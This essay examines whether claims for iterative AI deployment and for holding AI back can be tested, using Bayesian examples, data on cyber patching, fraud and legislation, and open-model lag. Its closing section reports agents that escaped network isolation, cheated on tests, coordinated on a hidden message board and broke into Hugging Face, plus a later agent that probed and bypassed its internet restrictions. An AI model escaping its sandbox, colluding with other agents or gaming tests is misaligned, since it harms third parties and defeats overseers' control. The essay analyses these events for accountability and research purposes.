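Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example is Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of accused witches. If a denounced woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Spee could see the pattern because he observed many cases, whereas someone who followed only one trial would have heard only half of the reasoning. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

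The rule allows the possible changes in confidence to differ in size. A LessWrong reference page, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. A proponent can therefore expect most releases to support iterative deployment slightly, as long as a few possible releases would count heavily against it.

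### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an observer initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the claim that release aids adaptation. The next release has three possible outcomes, and the observer estimates how likely each would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The numbers here are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| Outcome of the release | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Overall probability | Posterior |
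|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | about 0.65 |
| Harm, then correction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Harm without correction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.22 | about 0.27 |

The probability that the claim is true and harm is followed by correction is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The probability that the claim is false and harm is still followed by correction is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. This outcome therefore has an overall probability of 0.32, and the claim's posterior probability is 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. The same method gives the other two posteriors. Weighted by the overall probabilities of their outcomes, the three posteriors average 0.6, which equals the prior, so the observer has obeyed the rule.

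With these numbers, a corrected failure supports the claim more strongly than a harmless release does. If the system was too weak to do much damage, its release would probably have been harmless whether or not anyone adapted. A corrected failure at least shows that somebody responded to a problem. The observer can fairly count both good behaviour and a corrected failure as support, because an uncorrected failure would cut confidence by more than half.

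The strength of each piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 1.25 for a harmless release, 2 for a corrected failure and 0.25 for an uncorrected one. If releases were independent, one uncorrected failure would cancel two corrected ones, or about six harmless releases. In practice they are not. Six harmless releases of similar weak systems provide little more evidence than one, and none of them provides much evidence about a far stronger system.

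A critic can also dispute the numbers. Companies have commercial reasons to fix embarrassing faults, so corrected failures may be just as likely when release does not help society adapt. If their probability is 0.4 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a corrected failure should leave confidence at 0.6. This dispute is more useful than one about whether the record "reinforces" the strategy, because both sides can look for evidence on how often companies correct failures when society has not adapted.

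### What happens when "correction" comes to mean anything

The example works only if the observer decides what counts as correction before the release. Suppose instead that after every harmful release a proponent finds something to call a correction, such as a patch, a new safety team or a warier public. Nobody will report the third outcome. The proponent will announce "harm, then correction" whenever there is harm, so the announcement has the same probability as harm, which is 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The announcement should therefore lower confidence in the claim slightly, to about 0.56.

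A proponent who still uses the old figure of 0.75 breaks the rule. The release has a 0.46 chance of being harmless, which raises confidence to 0.65, and a 0.54 chance of causing harm, which now raises it to 0.75. The average is about 0.7, although the prior was 0.6. Before the release, the proponent can already expect to become more confident, entirely because the definition is flexible.

Even if the proponent relabels only half of the uncorrected failures as corrected, a reported correction should raise confidence only to about 0.63, not 0.75. Readers who hear only about the correction can't tell which figure to use.

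The word "adaptation" can also mean different things in different premises. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it corrected its own fault, which is little evidence that schools, courts or governments had adjusted to anything. To make the claim that society adapts testable, a definition of adaptation would have to specify who outside the company must respond, by when, and how an observer could tell that the response was working.

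### Why a policy is different from a hypothesis

A proponent might object that iterative deployment is a policy and that nobody should judge it like a scientific theory. This is partly right. A policy is a rule about what to do, so it can be wise or foolish but not true or false in the way a hypothesis can, and whether it is wise depends partly on what people value. Someone who insures a house that never burns down, for example, has not made a mistake. Even Popper thought untestable ideas could have value. He believed that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology.

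A policy still depends on claims about the world. Fire insurance makes sense only if houses sometimes burn and the insurer will pay. Iterative deployment depends on its four premises and on how it compares with other release policies. Someone could accept all of these claims and still refuse to expose current users to harm for the sake of future preparedness. Observation will not settle that disagreement, because it is about values. But even someone who cares only about preparedness should drop the policy if institutions do not use the time it gives them.

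Iterative deployment can also mean, more modestly, that OpenAI doesn't know what will happen and will adjust as it learns. That is a sensible way to act when forecasts are poor. But it still depends on the repairability claim, and on the factual assumption that OpenAI will act on a warning when doing so requires sacrifices.

Whether to release a system depends on the possible harm as well as the probability that release aids adaptation. A posterior of 0.75 leaves one chance in four that it does not. That may be acceptable for a system whose worst use is writing spam, but reckless for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. A cheap and reversible trial might be worth running even at a probability of 0.3.

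### Is the case for holding back any easier to test?

People who favour release make the same complaint about those who want to hold AI back. The fullest version is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. It responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The founders have an obvious interest in the answer, since their essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world, but that interest does not affect whether their argument is sound.

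Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to make predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand to see the superintelligence itself before believing in it, but without earlier predictions, they write, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and later claimed that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

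Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence from current models. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT's sycophantic update, as what one would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". But when a model is friendly, they reply that its makers trained it to seem friendly, so its behaviour is little evidence of its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office. The suspicion is logically possible, but there is no reason to hold it without specific evidence.

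Yudkowsky's own rule implies that if misbehaviour supports the theory of alien drives, good behaviour must count against it, though possibly by much less. Yudkowsky and Soares have not clearly broken this rule, because they say only that a model's friendly assurances are "not very much evidence", which still allows them to be some. They discount friendliness on the grounds that developers train models to imitate people on the internet. But people on the internet also threaten, cheat and flatter, so if imitation makes friendly behaviour weak evidence, it should also make some of the misbehaviour on their list weaker evidence.

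Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They say that every item on the list fits "human drives" better than alien ones, noting that Hitler, whom the chatbot Grok imitated, was a real person. But humans have misbehaved in so many ways that it is hard to think of AI misbehaviour that would not fit, and Popper found the same fault in Adler's theory. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, offers one possible exception, the fixation on spirals that GPT-4o and two of Anthropic's Claude models shared. The example is small and peculiar, but it could count against the claim because few people would have predicted it from human motives.

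Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day and "rarely, if ever" catch it planning to kill everyone. S.K.'s more important point in reply is that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If that is right, we should expect no such attempts whether or not the theory is true, so their absence barely changes its probability.

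This reply protects the theory, but it also shows why the theory is so hard to test. Someone might think there is an even chance that one of the ten stretches of ice between a lake's shore and its middle is weak, with each equally likely to be the weak one. If a walker crosses five safely, the probability that there is a weak stretch should fall from one half to one third, and after nine, to one in eleven. But if only the tenth stretch could be weak, nine safe crossings leave the probability at one half. Yudkowsky and Soares place the decisive danger at the equivalent of the tenth stretch, when an AI first becomes strong enough to win, and they argue that engineers must get alignment right before then because they will have no second try.

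Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line before the last stretch. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but not powerful enough to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice problems and correct them. This argument is better than the one about absent plots because observers can check it as systems improve. OpenAI's long-running model mildly supports it, because the model got round some of its restrictions but the company could still pause it. The argument would lose support if developers found that their corrections worked less well as systems grew harder to restrain.

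They also say that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI deployed them, observed problems and patched them. This repeats the learning claim and doesn't establish how much of the improvement OpenAI could have achieved through research and internal testing alone.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay rejects the demand for data. The commenter argues that many arguments about AI risk must rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour will not appear, or will be easy to counter, until systems are very capable. The commenter is right that an argument can be valid without experiments, but its premises still need support. The premise that "training tends to produce goals that developers did not intend" is a claim about how training works, and researchers can study it in weaker systems.

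Successful predictions about such systems do not automatically support the case for caution either. Another commenter on the Forum disputes that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their training goals. Researchers already knew about this. A 1998 paper describes a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards a target but not penalised for riding away. In Popper's terms, the prediction was not risky, because people with no theory of AI catastrophe would have made it too.

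*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the same forum, concedes more than the other replies. Its writer finds current models fairly well aligned but grants that the pessimists' case is hard to test. However well current models behave, a pessimist can say that future ones will be different, or that the models are hiding their real aims. Researchers might rule out hidden aims if they could read a model's aims from its internal workings, but the post calls this a very high bar and notes that it would not rule out future models being different.

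The same post suggests that much of the disagreement comes from priors. Optimists think people have made past technologies safe by trying them and fixing them, so they expect the same of AI. Pessimists think it is dangerous by default to build something that is more powerful than all humans and may not share their goals. Each side therefore puts the burden of proof on the other. If the available evidence is about as likely on either view, both sides can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree as much as before. In that case, the claim that AI will be manageable has also passed no more tests on this evidence than the claim that it will be catastrophic.

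Some claims by advocates of caution are testable. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Because that prediction had a date, it could be tested, and it failed. The failure is a reason to trust his forecasts less, though Shariatmadari rightly adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

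Holding back is also a policy, and like iterative deployment it rests on factual claims. Lawfare's review of the book identifies three unsettled questions on which its thesis depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Nobody can safely run a full test of the second, but researchers can gather evidence on the first, and the third will become clearer with time. "Wait until it is safe" is as open-ended as "release and learn" unless it comes with conditions for release. Advocates of holding back could make their view easier to falsify by naming the results that would lead them to allow a release.

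The book's position is also extreme. Someone can want a developer to test for six more months, or to start with a few hundred trusted users, simply because they think the extra time or smaller group will reveal serious faults with less harm. That doesn't require believing that superintelligence will kill everyone, and a developer can check it by counting the faults it finds.

### When caution is followed by nothing

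If a developer holds a system back and no harm follows, supporters can say that caution prevented the harm, and critics can say there was never any danger. The year 2000 computer problem, which Shariatmadari lists among the catastrophes that failed to arrive, led to the same kind of dispute. Programmers had spent years repairing software that might misread the new date, so the quiet New Year could mean either that the repairs had worked or that people had exaggerated the threat.

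Effective caution removes most of the evidence that could have shown whether it was necessary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 0.5 chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the chance that no harm appears is 0.2 if the developer releases it freely and 0.9 if the developer holds it back. A harmless system causes no harm under either policy. If no harm appears after a free release, the probability that the system was dangerous falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. If no harm appears after the developer holds it back, the probability falls only to about 0.47.

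A quiet period after a delay doesn't prove that the delay was pointless or that it worked. A quiet period after a release is also ambiguous, because society may have adapted or the system may have been too weak to require adaptation. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was somewhat more informative than a permanent delay would have been, because the company eventually published the full model and observers could at least see whether the misuse it had feared soon followed.

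## What would show that society is not adapting in time?

Observers can test the claim that society is adapting only if they can tell adaptation from luck, since either could explain a period of little harm after a release. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) helps separate the two by defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Diffusion is how widely people can use the capability and on what terms.

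This definition leaves out most of what developers do, such as withdrawing a faulty update or training a model to refuse requests for malware, because adaptation happens outside the model. In spear phishing, for instance, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick particular employees into giving away their passwords. A company can avoid some attacks by keeping its staff's contact details private. It can defend against others by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful attack, for example by planting false documents among the real ones.

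The success rate of attacks made with a fixed model is a better measure of adaptation than total harm. Suppose criminals send a hospital 1,000 emails written with a particular model, and 50 employees give up their passwords. Two years later the criminals send 3,000 emails written with the same model, and 60 employees do. Harm has risen, but the share of emails that work has fallen from 5% to 2%, so the hospital has probably adapted. Harm could also fall without any adaptation if the criminals lost interest in hospitals. An observer could account for changes in the number of attacks by sending the hospital harmless test emails written with that same model every year and counting how many work.

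### Awareness, preparation and reduced harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works. An observer can look for awareness of a risk, preparation for it, or a reduction in harm. The claim that society is adapting requires a reduction in harm, which can come long after awareness. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects.

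Much of the evidence that proponents cite is about awareness. A large number of users means that many people have tried a product, but they may have learned little about what it can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". Press attention has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because journalists write about AI whether or not society is coping. Awareness can also do harm. Bernardi and colleagues warn of a "liar's dividend", where a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people believe that nobody can tell the difference.

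New laws are evidence of preparation. In February 2024, less than three weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing restriction on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. That was fast, but we can't tell from the ruling whether fewer people went on to receive such calls or believe them.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the field of cybersecurity had reduced online risk to "a level society could live with", without eliminating it, and that AI would need something similar. This is the right kind of result to look for, and observers could use it to test the claim that society is adapting if OpenAI said what level of risk it had in mind.

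### How long does society have?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the time available for defence an "adaptation buffer". She defines it as the gap between the most advanced models and the models that almost anyone can get. During that gap, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

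The buffer is temporary because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She therefore thinks that trying to permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading would be ineffective and oppressive. But she supports modest delays and wants better forecasts so that preparation can start sooner.

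The buffer could begin with a developer's private test results rather than a public release, as long as the developer shares those results with people who can act on them.

Adaptation lag is the time between a capability becoming available and a working social response to it. The adaptation claim predicts that this lag will usually be shorter than both the time until serious misuse and the time until the next large step in capability. If serious misuse comes before the response, the harm happens before the protection is in place, and if the next large step comes first, people may have prepared for a system that no longer matters.

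The second deadline is less strict than the first, because some responses work against weak and strong systems alike. A rule that staff must call back on a known number before transferring money protects a company against both crude and perfect imitations of the boss's voice. A filter that detects the faults in crude imitations would need replacing once imitations improved.

### How far does capability move during a lag?

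The best-known time-based measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research non-profit METR (2026) found that the 50% time horizon on its tasks, most of them in software, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses METR's data since late 2024 and gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% time horizon, or four months if the data include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

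If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of L months. Over a 24-month lag, it grows by a factor of 64 if it doubles every four months, and by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every seven.

| What doubles, and over what period | Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold |
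| METR's 50% horizon, since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | about 48-fold |
| METR's 50% horizon, since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | about 300-fold |
| METR's 80% horizon, since late 2024, as AISI reads it | about 4 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| AISI's 80% horizon on cyber tasks, from late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.1 | about 34-fold |

If AI systems could do one-hour tasks at the start of the lag, they could do 11-hour tasks by the end of it at the slowest of these rates, and 64-hour tasks if the horizon doubled every four months. Being able to do tasks 64 times as long doesn't make a system 64 times as dangerous or as hard to defend against. These figures also assume that the trend continues for two years, and AISI warns that its own curve is not a prediction. The measurements are least certain for long tasks. METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated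 the times for the rest.

To turn the calculation into a test, someone has to decide what counts as a large step. Suppose it is an eightfold increase in the time horizon, or three doublings. Society then has 12 months to respond if the horizon doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven. A 24-month lag is too long in both cases, and if progress speeds up further, even more of it will happen during the same lag. A proponent could reasonably argue that eightfold is too small a step, but both sides should settle the size before they look at the lags.

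OpenAI partly concedes that adaptation could fail. Its 2025 recommendations described two views. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and gives people a chance to adapt. In the other, superintelligence arrives so fast that society would struggle to adapt in the "normal way". OpenAI thought the first view roughly fitted AI at its 2025 level. It did not say what measurement would show that it no longer did, but lags that regularly lasted longer than three doublings would be a good candidate.

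### How little time staged access may buy

Staged access should let defenders study a system before most people can use it. But this head start helps less if someone else soon publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

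For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which it would have roughly matched the best closed model. It counted the open model as a match if the closed one was not significantly better. The gap grows to six months if the open model has to have the higher estimated score.

The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate. Even if it were eight months rather than four, a school system or a parliament would have little time to respond.

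The gap also depends on the capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026. On short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, but on simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the time to prepare seems to have shrunk.

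Later evidence is more reassuring. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a newer open model. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing ways to exploit flaws in a web browser. This suggests that the buffer may be longer for the hardest kinds of attack. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks it could manage.

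OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how short a stage of deployment can be. Axios reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days" (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. That restriction could give defenders months, but it will lose much of its value if an open model matches those capabilities.

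Whether staged access lengthens the four-month buffer depends partly on how open models catch up. Some developers train their models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. If open models catch up mainly this way, withholding the stronger model from the public should slow them down, but if their developers rely mostly on their own research, the buffer will stay at four months.

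### Cyber defence

Many organisations don't install software updates within four months, though that ought to be enough time. IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026) summarises the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which looked at flaws that the American government lists as known to be exploited by attackers. The median time to patch one was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. SecurityWeek adds that organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on the list, down from 38%.

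The median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16. Multiplying each year's median by the share patched gives about four flaws in both years. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that defenders patched about the same number of flaws each year, despite having more to patch.

Attackers have meanwhile become much faster. In 2018, the average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, puts it at about minus seven days, which means attackers now routinely exploit a flaw before any patch exists. Faster patching can't prevent those attacks, so defenders also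 have to notice intrusions and limit the damage.

Mandiant's figures on how well organisations detect intrusions are mixed. Organisations discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. But the median time attackers spent inside a network before anyone detected them rose from 11 days to 14.

It is not clear how much of this has to do with AI. Verizon says attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. Kutscher does not think breaches in 2025 were "the direct result of AI", and blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. CPO Magazine points out that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the 2026 models existed.

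These figures therefore don't measure how well defenders are responding to the latest systems. They do show that patching was already getting slower before those systems arrived, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch and after many public warnings about AI and hacking. I would expect patching to have sped up if early release had been preparing organisations well, so this is modest evidence against the adaptation claim.

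The latest systems are also considerably stronger. In AISI's tests, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show what the model could do to a well-run company. AISI plans to add defences to its simulations.

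Testers could measure adaptation directly by running the same 2026 open model every year against copies of typical company networks, including the defences those companies use. If the model succeeded less often each year because of changes the companies had made, that would support the claim that society is adapting. A wave of serious intrusions caused by open models would count against the claim if the methods were ones that closed models had demonstrated months earlier and the victims had done nothing about them since.

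### Fraud with synthetic voices and video

Fraud is harder to measure, because victims often don't know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. Mandiant found that voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, accounted for 11% of intrusions in 2025 and had become the second most common way in. Attackers often called a company's IT help desk and talked the staff into letting them past its login checks. Kutscher does not attribute the increase to cloned voices, and a persuasive person can make the same call without AI, so it would be a mistake to count the whole 11% as a failure to adapt to AI.

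Email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions as automated controls improved, but Kutscher says attackers turned to the phone instead. Someone who looked only at email would conclude that companies had adapted, when part of the harm had just moved to phone calls. To measure reduced harm in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, an observer also has to count the attacks criminals turn to after a defence blocks their first choice.

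Test calls could avoid the problem of identifying synthetic voices. A bank could hire testers to call its staff every year with the same cloning tool and ask for a payment. A drop in the share of successful calls from, say, one in five to one in fifty, along with a drop in customers' losses to impersonation, would be evidence of adaptation. If the testers still succeeded as often after three years, even though every employee remembered the training courses and warnings, that would be evidence against it.

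### Legislation

Legislators have passed rules on AI, but many of them have not started to apply. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants, from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to begin.

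The duties that moved from August 2026 to December 2027 were delayed by 16 months. In that time, the time horizon would grow 16-fold if it doubles every four months, or about fivefold if it doubles every seven. But the time horizon is a poor guide to whether a hiring tool discriminates, and duties to keep records and have a human check decisions could be as useful for the systems of 2028 as for those of 2026. The delay is therefore better evidence that the institutions are slow than that their rules will be obsolete.

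The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Bernardi and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of people using open-weight models to make both, so the ban comes about three years after the harm, though some countries already had laws that covered part of it. This should have been one of the easier cases, because the capability was public, the harm was obvious and few people would have defended it.

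In the United States, several states have acted on their own. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). That is just over four years after ChatGPT's launch. California's comparable law took effect a year earlier. The adaptation claim compares the speed of legislation with that of AI, so these laws could still be too slow even if, as a proponent can reasonably say, they are fast for legislation.

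People also disagree about which laws would count as adaptation. OpenAI had wanted governments to have time to regulate, but in 2025 it said that almost all uses of that year's AI should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and objected to separate rules in 50 states. These positions could be consistent, because OpenAI might want governments to have time to write good laws and think most current proposals are bad. But if so, it can't cite the number of AI laws as a sign that society is adapting.

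A better sign of adaptation would be a regulator using the new duties to find and stop a harmful system, followed by fewer cases of the same harm than in places without such duties. It would count against the adaptation claim if the EU's duties were delayed again, or if they started on time but had no measurable effect by the end of the decade.

### Would the lags have been longer without early release?

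Proponents have a good reply, which is that society may be slow to adapt but would have been slower still if developers had kept their systems to themselves. They say patching would be no faster, and legislators would only now be starting to discuss chatbots. Bernardi and colleagues give this reply some support. They argue that early information gives people more time to find and carry out responses, and recommend staged release for that reason. As an example, they cite two American government research agencies that funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws.

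The reply is plausible, but it supports only the descriptive claim that release helps. Early release could shorten the time society takes to adapt from 36 months to 24, which would still be too late if society had only 12.

Early release can also change how much time society has to adapt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without early release society would need 36 months to respond and the next large step in capability would come after 30. The response would be six months late. Now suppose early release cuts the response time to 24 months but also attracts so much investment that the next step comes after 12. The response would then be 12 months late, even though society adapted faster. If the next step instead came after 27 months, society would be ready three months early. So a proponent has to show that early release shortens the response time by more than it shortens the time available,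 which requires estimating what would have happened without early release.

The kind of release that produced the warning also matters. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed models, prompted international warnings about cyberattacks in April 2026. AISI had tested Mythos Preview before deployment. If defenders can learn enough from such tests, a developer could shorten the defenders' lag without first giving the capability to the public. Public release may still do more to help schools and ordinary workplaces adapt, since people there seem less likely to act on a technical report.

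The reply becomes unfalsifiable if proponents use it for every lag, because they can always imagine that the lag would have been longer without the release. They could avoid this by making a forecast when they release a system. For example, a developer could predict that most large banks will be able to resist a new voice-cloning tool within nine months, and that they would have needed 18 months if the tool had stayed private. Anyone could check the nine-month prediction, although the 18-month estimate would be hard to check.

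## What would show that developers are not learning enough from release?

If society is slow to adapt, more depends on whether developers make each new system safer than the last. Someone who accepts the learning claim should expect four things to happen, and an observer could check whether each one did.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Real use reveals failures that testing missed | Testers had already noticed most of the serious failures that users report, or an affordable test would have found them |
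| The developer fixes these failures before a more capable system arrives | The next system arrives while known failures remain, or outside testers can still produce a failure after the developer reports fixing it |
| The class of failure does not return | Later systems fail in the same way about as often per task as before |
| The lessons carry over to more capable systems | A safeguard that worked on one model works much less well on its successor |

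The number of incidents can rise while the failure rate falls, as with phishing emails, so these tests need to use failure rates. Incident counts from news reports are a poor measure of recurrence unless the developer also publishes how many tasks its models did.

The class of failure also has to be the right size. A class as broad as "the model did something unwanted" will recur in every new system, while one particular flaw in one piece of software will recur in none, because the developer will have patched it. Acting outside authorised limits is a reasonable class between these two. It covers anything a model does that its instructions, or the restrictions on its environment, were supposed to prevent. Some cases are still unclear. OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while AISI was testing it, but nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could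 use their internet access, and AISI named this as a possible contributing cause.

### From the July attack to GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and looked for ways to cheat on the test.

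Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

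Earlier signs had appeared. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used that service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team saw some of this around the same time. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

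On 4 July the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI revoked their credentials, repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way onto the internet and a new way to leave messages.

This was a failed fix. It was not yet a recurrence, which requires a later system, because the model mainly responsible had been in training while the first message board existed. The failed fix counts against the prediction that developers fix what they find. OpenAI had repaired the flaws that the agents used, but the managers in charge of the response did not realise that agents were working together. OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signs "should have" triggered an earlier response, but the wording in the technical report is only "could have". Given the alert on 27 June, "should have" seems right.

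OpenAI traced the behaviour to several causes. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing parts of their environment unrelated to their task, and this probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

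OpenAI's product safeguards were also off during the test. The company later found that its product instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had a good reason to switch some safeguards off, because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, which could have warned staff without making the agents any less capable. OpenAI had largely learned how to catch this behaviour but had not applied that knowledge to its own tests.

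Some earlier lessons carried over. Several agents declined to join the attack, and some wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical. Others recognised that they were exceeding their instructions but went ahead. In one case, they did so after another agent had posted a message telling them to go.

In August OpenAI promised to improve isolation, monitor all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and set clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such specific promises are useful because outsiders can compare them with what happens next.

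According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions on 20 September while looking for information about someone who had written a blog post. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tested its restrictions, found a gap and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI classed this alert among the most severe, its staff took at least five times as long as the new rule allowed.

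This looks like a recurrence. OpenAI had quarantined the model behind the July attack, so a different model was presumably responsible, and the company had already reported what it was doing to prevent a repeat. The incident also casts some doubt on OpenAI's diagnosis. In August the company had partly blamed rewards that encouraged such behaviour, but it said that in September the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". Penalties take time to work, so an agent partway through training may still do things that further training would remove. If so, correct rewards are not enough to keep a model within its limits during training.

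The September incident was much less serious, though. The agent asked a chatbot some questions and did not break into another company, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. In July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

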